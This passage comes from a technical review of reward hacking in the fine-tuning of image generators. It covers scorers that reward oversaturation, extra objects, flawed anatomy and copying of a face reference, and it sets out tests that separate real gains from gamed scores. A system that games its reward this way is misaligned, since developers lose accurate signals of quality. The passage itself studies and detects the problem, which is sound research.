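| Preference model (HPSv2) | Saturated colours, vivid backgrounds, extra detail | Striking images probably win side-by-side comparisons |
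| Object detector with summed confidence | More and more copies of the object | Every further detection adds to the total |
| Object detector or alignment judge that checks the prompt | Plain scenes centred on the named objects | Clear objects are easy to detect, and little else counts |
| VLM description compared with the prompt | Words written into the image, cartoon style | Lettering changes the description, and cartoons may be easier to recognise |
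| Image classifier | The target animal's texture on another animal's body | The classifier relies on texture more than on shape |
| File size, with larger files scoring higher | High-frequency noise | Noise compresses badly |

Face-recognition rewards invite a different shortcut, copying the reference photograph.

### Does loss of variety need a faulty scorer?

Clark and colleagues saw the near-identical animals as a sign of deficiencies in the scorer. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that the problem is maximising the expected score at all.

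Fine-tuning without a KL penalty can reduce variety even when the scorer is perfectly accurate. Without the penalty, the objective is only the average score $\mathbb{E}_p[r]$, which reaches its maximum only if every image the generator produces gets the highest possible score, $r_{\max}$. Suppose such a scorer gives a tabby cat 8.0 and a ginger cat 7.9, and the base model draws both equally often. The optimal generator then draws only the tabby. A KL penalty would keep some ginger cats in the output.

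The paper also claims that reward hacking in general is "not due to deficiencies in existing rewards". That is too broad, because an accurate scorer would not have given eight turtles with a caption a higher score than six turtles without one.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) separates two failures. Semantic collapse, in which the image no longer shows anything recognisable, lowers the scores from models that compare the image with the prompt, such as ImageReward. Diversity collapse, in which the images become too alike, lowers the average distance between pairs of images. The paper measures this distance with LPIPS and DreamSim, which both compare neural network features. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) computes LPIPS both within one prompt and across all prompts. The distance across prompts matters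 for an aesthetic predictor because nothing in its score prevents images for different prompts, such as a hedgehog and a goose, from converging as well.

Both failures tend to be worse than published images show. Black and colleagues took their sample images from the last checkpoint before each generator began to deteriorate. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* did the same for its DDPO and DRaFT samples.

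### Aesthetic predictors and the drift towards artwork

When Black and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with the LAION predictor as the scorer, its outputs changed from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. Artwork dominated the predictor's top-rated training images, so the predictor could easily use resemblance to artwork as a sign of a high rating.

The DDPO run that Yan and colleagues compared with their stage-based method SGPO gives figures for the cost. It raised the aesthetic score by about half a point, with these effects on measures that had played no part in training:

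| Measure | Base model | After DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.280 | 0.266 |
| PickScore | 21.29 | 20.99 |
| CLIP match with the prompt | 0.243 | 0.239 |
| Variety (LPIPS) | 0.646 | 0.601 |
| NIQE (lower is better) | 4.131 | 6.967 |

NIQE, which measures how far an image's fine statistics depart from those of natural photographs, worsened by far the most, while the match with the prompt hardly changed. The generator still drew the right subjects, but with less variety and an unnatural surface. We would also expect a successful painting to have a worse NIQE, so we can't tell from NIQE alone whether the images were damaged or only changed in style. Both preference scores fell, which suggests that at least part of the change was damage.

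The training method matters too. TDPO, designed to limit over-optimisation, reached a slightly higher aesthetic score of 6.07 in the same comparison but had the lowest variety of all the methods, at 0.517. These results come from a competitor's runs of TDPO, so they may understate how well it works. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan and colleagues say that maximising aesthetic or semantic scores typically produces higher contrast and sharper but distorted features.

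### Preference models favour colour and detail

HPSv2's score depends on the prompt, so a generator trained on it should be less likely to lose the subject completely, which an aesthetic predictor allows. Fine-tuning on HPSv2 can help generators follow prompts. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on a mixture of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score, and it almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the base model did so less than half the time.

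The same generator also produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, which Clark and colleagues call over-generalisation. Detailed images won comparisons on most prompts, and the generator added detail on all of them. Training with HPSv2 alone led to more colourful and less photorealistic images, probably because people notice colour at a glance but have to look closely to find a malformed hand. Other runs with preference rewards have produced garbled text and unwanted photorealism, so the direction of drift varies between preference models.

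The gain from fine-tuning can be specific to the scorer. Clark and colleagues report average HPSv2 scores of 0.2695 for the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.3536 for their best fine-tuned version. None of the ordinary generators in their comparison averaged above 0.28, including SDXL, a larger and newer model. The fine-tuned model's lead over SDXL is several times the gap between the two base models. That lead is more likely to come from HPSv2 extrapolating to images unlike those the annotators compared than from an improvement of that size in the images.

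A second comparison supports this. With the simplest version of the method ($K=1$), training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while training on PickScore raised it by 0.018, less than a quarter as much, even though both scorers are supposed to measure human preference.

Fine-tuning also changed how the image categories ranked by score. Before fine-tuning, photographs narrowly had the highest HPSv2 score of the four categories, at 0.2727. In the best HPSv2-trained version they had the lowest, at 0.3480, compared with 0.3560 for paintings. When PickScore was the training reward, photographs still ranked first in the same version of the method and came second to animation in the $K=1$ version. This pattern fits the loss of photorealism that Clark and colleagues saw by eye.

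ImageReward, another preference model, led to milder over-optimisation. Black and colleagues used it as the reward for training on four prompts, with the aesthetic score as a check. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. They describe this over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

### Detectors, classifiers and descriptions

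A prompt checker's shortcuts come from the way it turns detections into a score. It doesn't measure beauty, so it doesn't reward saturated colour. Clark and colleagues used the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and rewarded an object detector's summed confidence for strawberries. During training, the bowls filled with more and more strawberries. The reward formula was at fault because the sum has no maximum at a sensible number of strawberries, unlike a counting reward, which falls once the image contains too many objects.

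Their experiment with an image classifier reveals more about the scorer. They prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded it when ResNet-50, a standard classifier, labelled the result a cat. The animals kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Earlier research had found that such classifiers rely more on texture than shape, and training on the score led the generator to exploit this weakness.

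Shortcuts can also be accidental. Black and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with the LLaVA description reward on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The images matched the prompts much better after training, but nearly all also became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Pictures of animals doing human activities are more often cartoons in the base model's training data, so the generator may have drawn on the nearest examples. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case the style itself raises the score. Only the second would be a fault of the scorer. Scoring matched pairs of photographs and cartoons would help to show which explanation is right.

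### Four rewards on the same generator

The results so far come from different generators, prompts and training methods. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers on one generator, Janus-Pro, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janus-Pro generates an image token by token, much as a language model generates text, rather than by denoising, so the findings apply to diffusion models only by analogy.

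They used four rewards:

- HPS, which is the preference model HPSv2.
- GDino, a score from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries.
- ORM, a multimodal language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and GDino together.

Training ran for three epochs, or about 3,000 steps. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps for HPS because the measurements begin to collapse soon afterwards. They tracked eight scorers throughout, including DeQA, which rates technical image quality.

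| Training reward | Rose | Fell | Visual signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | GDino, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours, less accurate objects |
| GDino | GDino | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes around one object, less variety and realism |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | The same as for GDino |
| HPS + GDino | Both, more moderately | No sharp fall | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

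Three broader scorers, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. PickScore is a preference model like HPS, and VQAScore checks images against prompts, as ORM does, so both should have risen if training had improved preference or prompt-following in general. Their failure to rise is more telling than a drop in GDino under HPS training, which might only mean that GDino and HPS measure different things.

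Adding the detector to HPS made training more stable but did not remove the saturated colours. Hong and colleagues explain that training still favoured gains in HPS. A detector can offset the loss of accurate objects because it measures object accuracy, but it does not penalise saturated colours when the objects are still recognisable.

Separate benchmarks show a less uniform decline. On WISE, where GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, the smaller Janus-Pro improved under every reward. HPS raised its realism from 0.3550 to 0.4515. On the larger model, HPS lowered realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745 and consistency from 0.4340 to 0.4160. Under the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires a result worse than the base model, the WISE scores show it for HPS only on the larger model. The smaller model was already weak, so a crude reward could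 still help it. ORM improved all three measures on both models, although human preference scores fell during training with ORM.

### Flaws that the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues also found what they call structural artefacts under every reward. Examples included tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, people with duplicate limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

They assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether scorers penalise such flaws. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other flawed. A scorer earned 1 point for rating the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise.

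| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

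Random guessing would pick the clean image in about 101 of 202 pairs, give or take 7. HPS and DeQA fell within that range, so they did no better than chance on these pairs. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse than chance, more often scoring the flawed image higher.

The prompt checkers differ from these scorers in a way the accuracy figures don't show. GDino gave the two images the same score in 143 pairs. In the other 59, it preferred the clean image 46 times (78%), close to ArtifactReward's rate. In group-based training such as GRPO, a tie neither encourages nor discourages the flaw, whereas a scorer that prefers flawed images makes them more common.

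The scores can conflict. In one pair of images for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS and ORM both scored the flawed image higher than the clean one (0.2896 to 0.2272 for HPS, 1.0 to 0.6027 for ORM), while GDino gave both images 0.9.

Hong and colleagues treat structural artefacts as a deeper form of reward hacking, but the evidence for this is weaker than for oversaturation. Their main evidence is that ArtifactReward did not rise meaningfully during training under any of the existing scorers. Training therefore failed to remove the flaws, but it may not have caused them, since Janus-Pro may have drawn bent rackets from the start. The Aesthetic Score favours flawed images, which is a better reason to suspect reward hacking, at least for that scorer.

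### A scorer for artefacts

ArtifactReward, the scorer in the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It consists of an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and a question about the image. The score is the share of probability that the model gives to the answer "no", meaning no artefacts:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.25.

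The model's weights never change. Hong and colleagues optimised only the wording of the question, with about 200 generated images that they had labelled as clean or flawed:

1. Start with a plain question, such as whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts.
2. Collect the images that the model classifies wrongly with this question.
3. Have a language model work out what went wrong in a sample of these errors and rewrite the question accordingly.
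4. Rate every old and new question by the log-likelihood $y \log p_{\text{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$, where $y$ is 1 for a flawed image and 0 for a clean one, and $p_{\text{yes}}$ is now the normalised share, $1-R$.
5. Keep the best few questions and return to step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The optimised question lists irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors. It also instructs the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. Without that instruction, the scorer could penalise paintings for their style.

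They then added ArtifactReward to each of the training rewards. The table gives WISE scores without it and with it.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.6115 → 0.5470 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 |
| GDino | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.4395 → 0.5065 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 |
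| ORM | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.5060 → 0.5095 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.5975 → 0.5840 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5960 → 0.5210 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.6755 → 0.5880 |

Realism rose in every case. The aesthetic score fell clearly only where HPS was part of the reward, and it rose with GDino alone. Hong and colleagues regard the fall as an expected side effect of less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o, the benchmark's judge, had evidently given the oversaturated images extra credit for beauty. Consistency with the prompt, which makes up 70% of the overall WISE score, rose only from 0.2960 to 0.3000 for HPS on the smaller model.

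In the table, adding the GDino detector to HPS raised realism by 0.095 on the larger model, about half of the 0.186 that ArtifactReward added. On the smaller model, GDino added 0.029 and ArtifactReward added 0.125.

On EvalAlign, a benchmark for visual faithfulness, ArtifactReward raised the HPS-trained smaller model's score from 0.7569 to 0.9302. On a third benchmark, the gains were smaller and a few scores fell slightly. For example, the overall score of the larger model trained on HPS and GDino fell from 1.0156 to 1.0152.

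The accuracy of 0.80 calls for more caution because Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept the roughly 200 images used to shape the question separate from the 202 test pairs. If the two sets overlap, the scorer was partly tested on its training examples. The risk of overfitting is smaller than for a network with retrained weights, since a few sentences can't encode 200 images, but the procedure still selects the wording that works best on those images, an advantage the other scorers did not have.

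The benchmark gains don't depend on those pairs, but all three benchmarks use language or vision-language models to rate the images, and the paper includes no human study of the results. A vision-language judge could miss the same flaws as ArtifactReward, which is also a vision-language model prompted with a question.

Hong and colleagues also do not test whether a generator can game ArtifactReward under longer training. It might learn to avoid hands and rackets, or find some cue that makes "no" more likely. Black and colleagues' turtles are a precedent, since that reward also depended on a vision-language model's output about the image.

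## Why does a face-recognition reward teach copying?

A face-similarity score compares the generated face with a photograph, and the photograph matches itself perfectly. The score therefore has a known best image, which aesthetic and preference scorers lack. A generator can raise the score through the copy-paste shortcut, in which it reproduces the photograph's pose, expression and lighting along with the person's features.

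### From a face to a score

Before FaceSim can compare two faces, a program has to find them. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, find faces with the RetinaFace detector, ignore detections with a confidence below 0.7, and pass a crop of each remaining face to ArcFace.

ArcFace learns its embeddings through a classification task, in which it learns one direction in the embedding space for each person in the training photographs. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle between a photograph's embedding and person $j$'s direction, and let $y$ be the person in the photograph. Training lowers the loss

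$$-\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $s$ is a constant and $m$ is a margin that enlarges the angle to the right person only. Suppose a photograph lies 40° from the right person's direction and 50° from someone else's. An ordinary classifier would already get it right. With a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29°, the loss treats the first angle as 69°, so training keeps moving the photograph closer to the right direction. After training, developers drop the per-person directions and keep the network, which can then compare people who were not in its training data.

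The cosine can serve directly as a reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Aligner*, minimised $1 - \text{FaceSim}$, which has the same effect.

### Why the reference scores highest

Identical crops have identical embeddings, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. For any generated face $\hat{x}$ and reference $x$,

$$\text{FaceSim}(\hat{x}, x) \leq 1 = \text{FaceSim}(x, x).$$

If the only reward is facial similarity to a single reference image, copying that image earns the maximum score of 1. Other images can also score 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction as the reference's, but copying is probably the easiest solution to learn because these generators receive the reference as an input.

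This matters mainly because photographs of the same person have close but not identical embeddings. If the embeddings were identical, the generator could score 1 in any pose. ArcFace's loss does not force them to be identical, because it never compares two photographs of the same person directly and is already small once each embedding is much closer to its own person's direction than to anyone else's. The trained network is a fixed function of the pixels, so any difference between two embeddings must come from something that differs between the photographs, such as pose, expression, lighting, age or sharpness.

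A simple model shows what this does to the reward. Suppose the reference's embedding is $a u + b w$, where $u$ is a direction common to all photographs of the person and $w$ is a direction specific to this photograph. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Another photograph of the person has the embedding $a u + b w'$, so

$$\text{FaceSim} = a^2 + b^2\,(w \cdot w').$$

If $a^2 = 0.6$ and the two photographs have nothing in common beyond the person, so that $w \cdot w' = 0$, the score is 0.6. A face with no photograph-specific part, if one existed, would score 0.77, the square root of 0.6. To score higher than that, a face must also match $w$ to some degree. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$, a copy's lead of 0.4 over the other photograph multiplies its relative frequency by $e^{4}$, or about 55.

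Borse and colleagues provide only indirect evidence of such photograph-specific traces. They count two faces as the same person when the cosine is at least 0.5, so the reward continues to rise well past the point where the faces count as a match. They also warn that their method can degrade with extreme poses and heavy occlusion, although the detector may be partly responsible. Neither point shows how much of the score above 0.5 depends on pose and how much on lighting. One way to measure this would be to train a second network to predict head angle or lighting from the embedding alone.

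### One person and one photograph

ID-Aligner was an early use of the reward, and Chen and colleagues believed it to be the first method to apply reward feedback to identity-preserving generation. They started from IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds a face photograph into Stable Diffusion, and trained it through a single late denoising step, as ReFL does. The embeddings came from FaceNet, an older recognition network. (The paper swaps its role with that of the face detector, MTCNN.)

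A second reward, for aesthetics, added a score from ImageReward, further trained on the team's own preference data, to a score from a model that detects distorted bodies. To make examples of distortion, Chen and colleagues extracted a person's pose from a photograph, twisted it at random and generated a new image with ControlNet, a network that makes a generator follow a given pose. The identity loss had a weight of 0.2 and the aesthetic loss a weight of 0.001.

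| Measure | SD 1.5, before → after | SDXL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Face similarity | 0.739 → 0.800 | 0.512 → 0.619 |
| Whole image compared with the reference (CLIP) | 0.684 → 0.727 | 0.541 → 0.602 |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP) | 22.0 → 20.6 | 24.5 → 23.7 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.54 → 5.59 | 5.85 → 5.88 |

Prompt alignment fell on both generators. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the focus on identity, which leaves less attention for the text. Copying would have the same effect, because framing and expression taken from the reference can conflict with the prompt. Whole-image similarity rose, which they read as better preservation of identity, but copied lighting or background would also raise it. The main results include no measure of copying.

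High face similarity can accompany rigid images even without reward fine-tuning. InstantID, a rival method, scored 0.783 for face similarity, the highest of the methods tested on SDXL. But for the prompt "a * holding a glass of wine", where the asterisk stands for the person, it produced only a head portrait, while the other methods could show half the body. Chen and colleagues attribute this to InstantID's spatial control network, which ties the output closely to an input map of the face.

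They also made a version that trains a small set of extra weights (LoRA) for each person on five photographs. Its reward compares the generated face with the average of the five embeddings. In the simple model above, if the photographs have nothing in common beyond the person, the parts specific to each photograph largely cancel in the average. An ordinary new photograph of the person scores 0.73 and a copy of one of the five scores 0.82, so the advantage of copying is about 0.10 instead of 0.40. Shen and colleagues' pool of reference faces for video builds on a similar idea.

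Even with the averaging, the generator can still learn to copy, because this version also keeps the ordinary training loss on the same five photographs. At one image per update for 2,000 updates, it trains on each photograph about 400 times.

### Several people and several photographs

With two reference people in one scene, the reward also has to determine which generated face should resemble which person. Generators often leave out one person, or combine one person's face with another's clothes. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UMO*, handle this with a matching rule for $M$ reference faces and $N$ generated ones:

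1. Compute the similarity $e_{jk}$ between every generated face $j$ and every reference $k$.
2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.
3. Add the similarities of the matched pairs, subtract those of all other pairs, and divide by $MN$:

$$R = \frac{1}{MN}\Big(\sum_{\text{matched}} e_{jk} - \sum_{\text{unmatched}} e_{jk}\Big).$$

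Suppose the first generated face has similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 to references A and B, and the second has 0.3 and 0.6. The best matching assigns the first face to A and the second to B, for a total similarity of 1.3. The reward is $(0.7 + 0.6 - 0.2 - 0.3)/4 = 0.2$.

Cheng and colleagues used reward backpropagation to apply this to two generators that accept several reference images. They measured face similarity and also ID-Conf, which for each reference person is 1 minus the ratio of the second-best generated face's similarity to the best one's. A high ID-Conf means that, for each person, one generated face matches that person much better than the others do. The scores below are from the XVerseBench test set, on a scale up to 100.

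| Generator | Face similarity, one subject | Face similarity, several subjects | ID-Conf, several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 47.91 → 80.89 | 31.82 → 69.09 | 61.06 → 78.06 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.41 → 91.57 | 40.81 → 71.59 | 62.02 → 77.74 |

Most of the gain in similarity came from using any face reward. On UNO with several subjects, the single-reference reward raised similarity to 65.16, while ID-Conf reached only 65.28. The matching rule added about 4 points to similarity but nearly 13 to ID-Conf, so its main benefit was to keep the subjects' identities distinct.

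Cheng and colleagues do not measure copying, and the scores above cannot rule it out because a copied face would do well on both. Their training data does discourage copying to some extent. The real data comes from long videos, with the target image and the reference faces taken from different clips. The ordinary training loss, which they keep alongside the reward, therefore favours showing the same person in a new shot.

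This restraint may be weak. Training on the same data without the reward raised face similarity only from 31.82 to 33.94. Cheng and colleagues attribute this small gain to the small part faces play in that loss. If the loss has little effect on resemblance, it probably has little effect on copied expressions either.

A separate test, OmniContext, uses GPT-4.1 to rate how well images follow the prompt and keep their subjects. After reward training, the combined score rose from 4.71 to 5.34 for UNO and barely changed for OmniGen2, from 7.18 to 7.16, so the training evidently did not ruin the scenes. But a prompt such as "The man on the beach", one of the paper's examples, does not specify the angle of the head, so a face copied from the reference would satisfy it.

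With several people, an exact copy also no longer gets the highest reward theoretically possible. The reward for a face matched to A is its similarity to A minus its similarity to B. If A and B have a similarity of 0.1, a copy of A scores 0.9 before the division by $MN$. An embedding in the direction of A minus B would score 1.34, with a similarity of only 0.67 to A and −0.67 to B. Real faces may never reach a similarity that negative, but the reward still favours exaggerating whatever distinguishes A from B, and a generator might respond by drawing caricatures. Cheng and colleagues do not test for this.

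### Rewarding faces that differ

Text-to-image generators have the opposite problem in group scenes, where they often give several people the same face. DisCo, by Borse and colleagues, rewards dissimilarity between faces and uses no reference photograph that the generator could copy. The first part of the reward is 1 minus the highest similarity between any two faces in an image, or 0.5 if the detector finds fewer than two faces.

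When fine-tuned on diversity alone, the generator gamed the reward by arranging faces in unnatural grids and by drawing fewer people than the prompt asked for, for example five instead of seven. Five faces form only 10 pairs, compared with 21 for seven, so a smaller group is less likely to contain two similar faces. Borse and colleagues also report that duplicates moved from within images to across them, so that the same face appeared once in each of several pictures.

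They added three further rewards. A count reward is 1 if the number of detected faces equals the number in the prompt and 0 otherwise. A quality reward uses HPSv3 to discourage grids and distorted faces. The third, for diversity across a group of images, works by leaving out one image at a time. If $S$ is the average similarity between all faces in the group and $S_{-i}$ is the average without image $i$, the reward for image $i$ is

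$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{5(S - S_{-i})}}.$$

If removing an image lowers the average similarity from 0.30 to 0.25, that image repeats faces from elsewhere and scores 0.44. If removing it raises the average to 0.35, it scores 0.56.

The table shows the results for FLUX.1 Krea, a generator specialised for a particular look, as Borse and colleagues added each part. Identity spread is the number of distinct faces across all test images divided by the number of people in the prompts.

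| Training | Correct count (%) | No duplicates within image (%) | Identity spread (%) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.6 | 45.8 | 50.6 | 31.2 |
| Diversity within images | 66.2 | 78.6 | 50.8 | 31.7 |
| + diversity across images | 67.3 | 80.2 | 72.5 | 32.0 |
| + count | 81.1 | 83.2 | 68.3 | 31.9 |
| + quality | 79.2 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 32.4 |
| + easier prompts first | 83.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 32.2 |

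Borse and colleagues say that the first reward made identity spread collapse, but the spread only went from 50.6 to 50.8. That still fits their account of duplicates moving from within images to across them. For example, two images of four people each might contain the faces A, A, B, C and D, D, E, F. If the generator changes them to A, B, C, D and A, B, E, F, neither image contains a duplicate, but there are still six distinct faces out of eight. Undercounting may also have held the spread down, because missing people still count in the denominator.

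The effect does not always occur. On FLUX.1-dev, a more general model, training with all the rewards except the one for diversity across images still raised identity spread from 50.5 to 80.1. Training for the same length with that reward included gave 97.4, though the weight on the count reward also differed slightly.

The HPSv2 quality score did not reliably indicate the grids. On Krea, the version without the quality reward had grid-like arrangements but scored 31.9, above the base model's 31.2. On FLUX.1-dev, a version without the quality reward scored 29.3, below the base model's 31.7.

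The final FLUX.1-dev version produced the correct number of people in 92.4% of images, up from 70.8%. The share of images without duplicates rose from 48.2% to 98.6%, and identity spread reached 98.3%. These face metrics use the same detector and ArcFace embeddings as the reward, so they are not a held-out check. Two other results suggest that the faces do look different. In a study with 25 people and 22 pairs of images, participants' judgements of which image had more varied faces agreed with the duplicate metric throughout. Average clothing similarity also fell from 0.73 to 0.65, although the reward measured only faces.

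### Restoring a particular photograph

Sometimes the task is to copy the pose and expression of one image. Face restoration, for example, tries to recover the original from a blurred or compressed photograph. In *DiffusionReward*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two restoration models, DiffBIR and OSEDiff, with a scorer for perceived quality. They made the scorer by training HPSv2 further on 117,540 pairs of face images. Its scores matched people's preferences on 87.78% of 360 labelled pairs, compared with 63.05% for the original HPSv2.

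Because this is a preference model and not a face-recognition network, it led to different failures. Wu and colleagues describe two styles that appear across different people and have no basis in the photographs. In the more severe one, all faces take on the same almost painterly look, with sharp features but little realism. In the other, faces have repeated blemishes such as acne marks, or look slightly uncanny and too smooth.

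Their remedy updates the scorer during fine-tuning. After every ten updates of the restoration model:

1. The latest restoration model restores a batch of degraded photographs.
2. The scorer rates each restored face, $\hat{x}$, and the original photograph, $x$.
3. Training adjusts the scorer's weights to lower

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(\hat{x})}},$$

which falls as the original's score rises above the restored face's. If acne marks have been earning a high score, they now appear mainly in the images that the scorer learns to rate lower.

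In Wu and colleagues' example images, the acne marks disappear when the scorer is updated. The measurements are less direct evidence. Before the reward was part of training, the losses that keep the restored face close to the original had lowered MUSIQ, an automatic rating of image quality, from the base model's 74.46 to 54.70 on DiffBIR and from 73.41 to 69.85 on OSEDiff. Adding the reward with a fixed scorer raised MUSIQ to 71.12 and 69.97, so the remaining gap from the base models is not clear evidence of reward hacking. Updating the scorer raised MUSIQ further, to 74.82 and 75.24, and also raised the aesthetic score on both models.

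The method also needs a correct original to compare with each output. Restoration developers have one because they degrade good photographs themselves. When a generator places a person in a new scene, there is usually no such photograph.

### Copying, collapse and memorisation

People use "memorisation" for at least three faults, which differ in what the output repeats and therefore in what we have to compare it with.

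| Fault | What the output repeats | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The reference image that the user supplied | Output and reference, for pose, expression and lighting |
| Collapse | The generator's other outputs | Outputs for different noise, prompts or references |
| Reproducing training images | An image from the training data that the user did not supply | Output and training data |

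Changing the reference photograph shows whether a generator is copying or has collapsed. A generator that copies will follow the new photograph, while a collapsed one will produce much the same picture as before. Measuring variety can fail to detect copying, because a generator that reproduces a hundred different reference photographs has outputs as varied as those photographs. The painterly faces in restoration are a partial collapse, in which the style repeats but the person changes.

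Reward fine-tuning could affect the third fault in two ways. First, it can make the generator produce an already memorised image more often, if the scorer rates that image highly. This could plausibly happen with a memorised painting under an aesthetic reward. The reward introduces no new training images, because policy-gradient methods and reward backpropagation work on images that the generator makes itself. Second, ReFL and UMO keep the ordinary training loss alongside the reward, and that loss uses real images.

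Cheng and colleagues, Borse and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues do not test whether fine-tuning made their generators reproduce training images more often. A basic test would generate images from the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and count the near-copies of training images in each set. The test would need more care for ID-Aligner's five-photograph version, because its reference images are also its training images and the first and third faults coincide.

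## How can a real improvement be told from a gamed score?

Developers can run the tests for gaming that need only computing time at every checkpoint, and keep those that need people or extra photographs for a few candidates. They should fix the prompts and starting noise in advance. They should also run every test on the base model, because a fine-tuned generator's results mean little without that comparison.

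### Plot the training score against held-out scorers

The first test is to score the same images with models that were not used in training. He et al. fine-tuned on GenEval and on text rendering, then checked the results with an aesthetic predictor, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and a CLIP score that measures how well the image matches the prompt. If the training score keeps rising after the held-out scores level off or start to fall, the generator may be gaming the reward.

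A rise in a held-out score is weaker evidence than it seems if the two scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose the training score is $r = q + s + e$ and the held-out score is $r' = q + s + e'$. Here $q$ is true quality, $s$ is an error that both scorers make, and $e$ and $e'$ are errors specific to each. Assume that all four vary independently over the base model's images. When fine-tuning starts to favour images with a high $r$, each average rises in proportion to its covariance with $r$:

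- true quality by $\text{Var}(q)$
- the held-out score by $\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(s)$
- the training score by $\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(e)$

If the three variances are equal, a 3-point gain in the training score comes with a 2-point gain in the held-out score and only a 1-point gain in real quality. The held-out score excludes the training scorer's own error but still includes all of the error the two scorers share.

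Shared errors can come from training data, such as labels from annotators who prefer vivid colours, or from architecture. The LAION aesthetics predictor uses CLIP's image vectors, so a flaw in those vectors affects both its score and a CLIP score. Scorers can also miss the same flaws for unrelated reasons. HPSv2 and DeQA both did no better than chance on the pairs of clean and flawed images described earlier, so agreement between them doesn't show whether an image has bent rackets or extra limbs.

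### Two face-recognition networks can reward the same pasted face

A second face-recognition network helps against one kind of gaming. If the generator has found a pixel pattern that raises the ArcFace similarity score without making the face look more like the person, the pattern will probably not raise the second network's score.

Adding a second face-recognition network does not help detect copying, because an exact copy of the reference photograph has a cosine similarity of 1 in any such network. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) averages the similarities from ArcFace, FaceNet and AdaFace to reduce the bias of any single network, but a pasted reference photograph still scores 1.000.

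This affects published rankings. In *MultiHuman-Testbench*, Borse, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave generators photographs of up to five people and measured the ArcFace similarity between the generated faces and those same photographs. Among methods without pose or position guides, OmniGen came second with 49.4 out of 100 and their improved version of it came first with 54.5. They say both models tend to "copy" faces. In video, *AnyID* (2026) attributes another model's top score for subject consistency to copy-pasting, but that is a competitor's explanation.

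### Measure variety within a group

Most held-out scorers rate one image at a time and so miss mode collapse. To detect it, developers generate a group of $G$ images from one prompt, compute an embedding $e_i$ for each, and average the distance over all pairs:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big).$$

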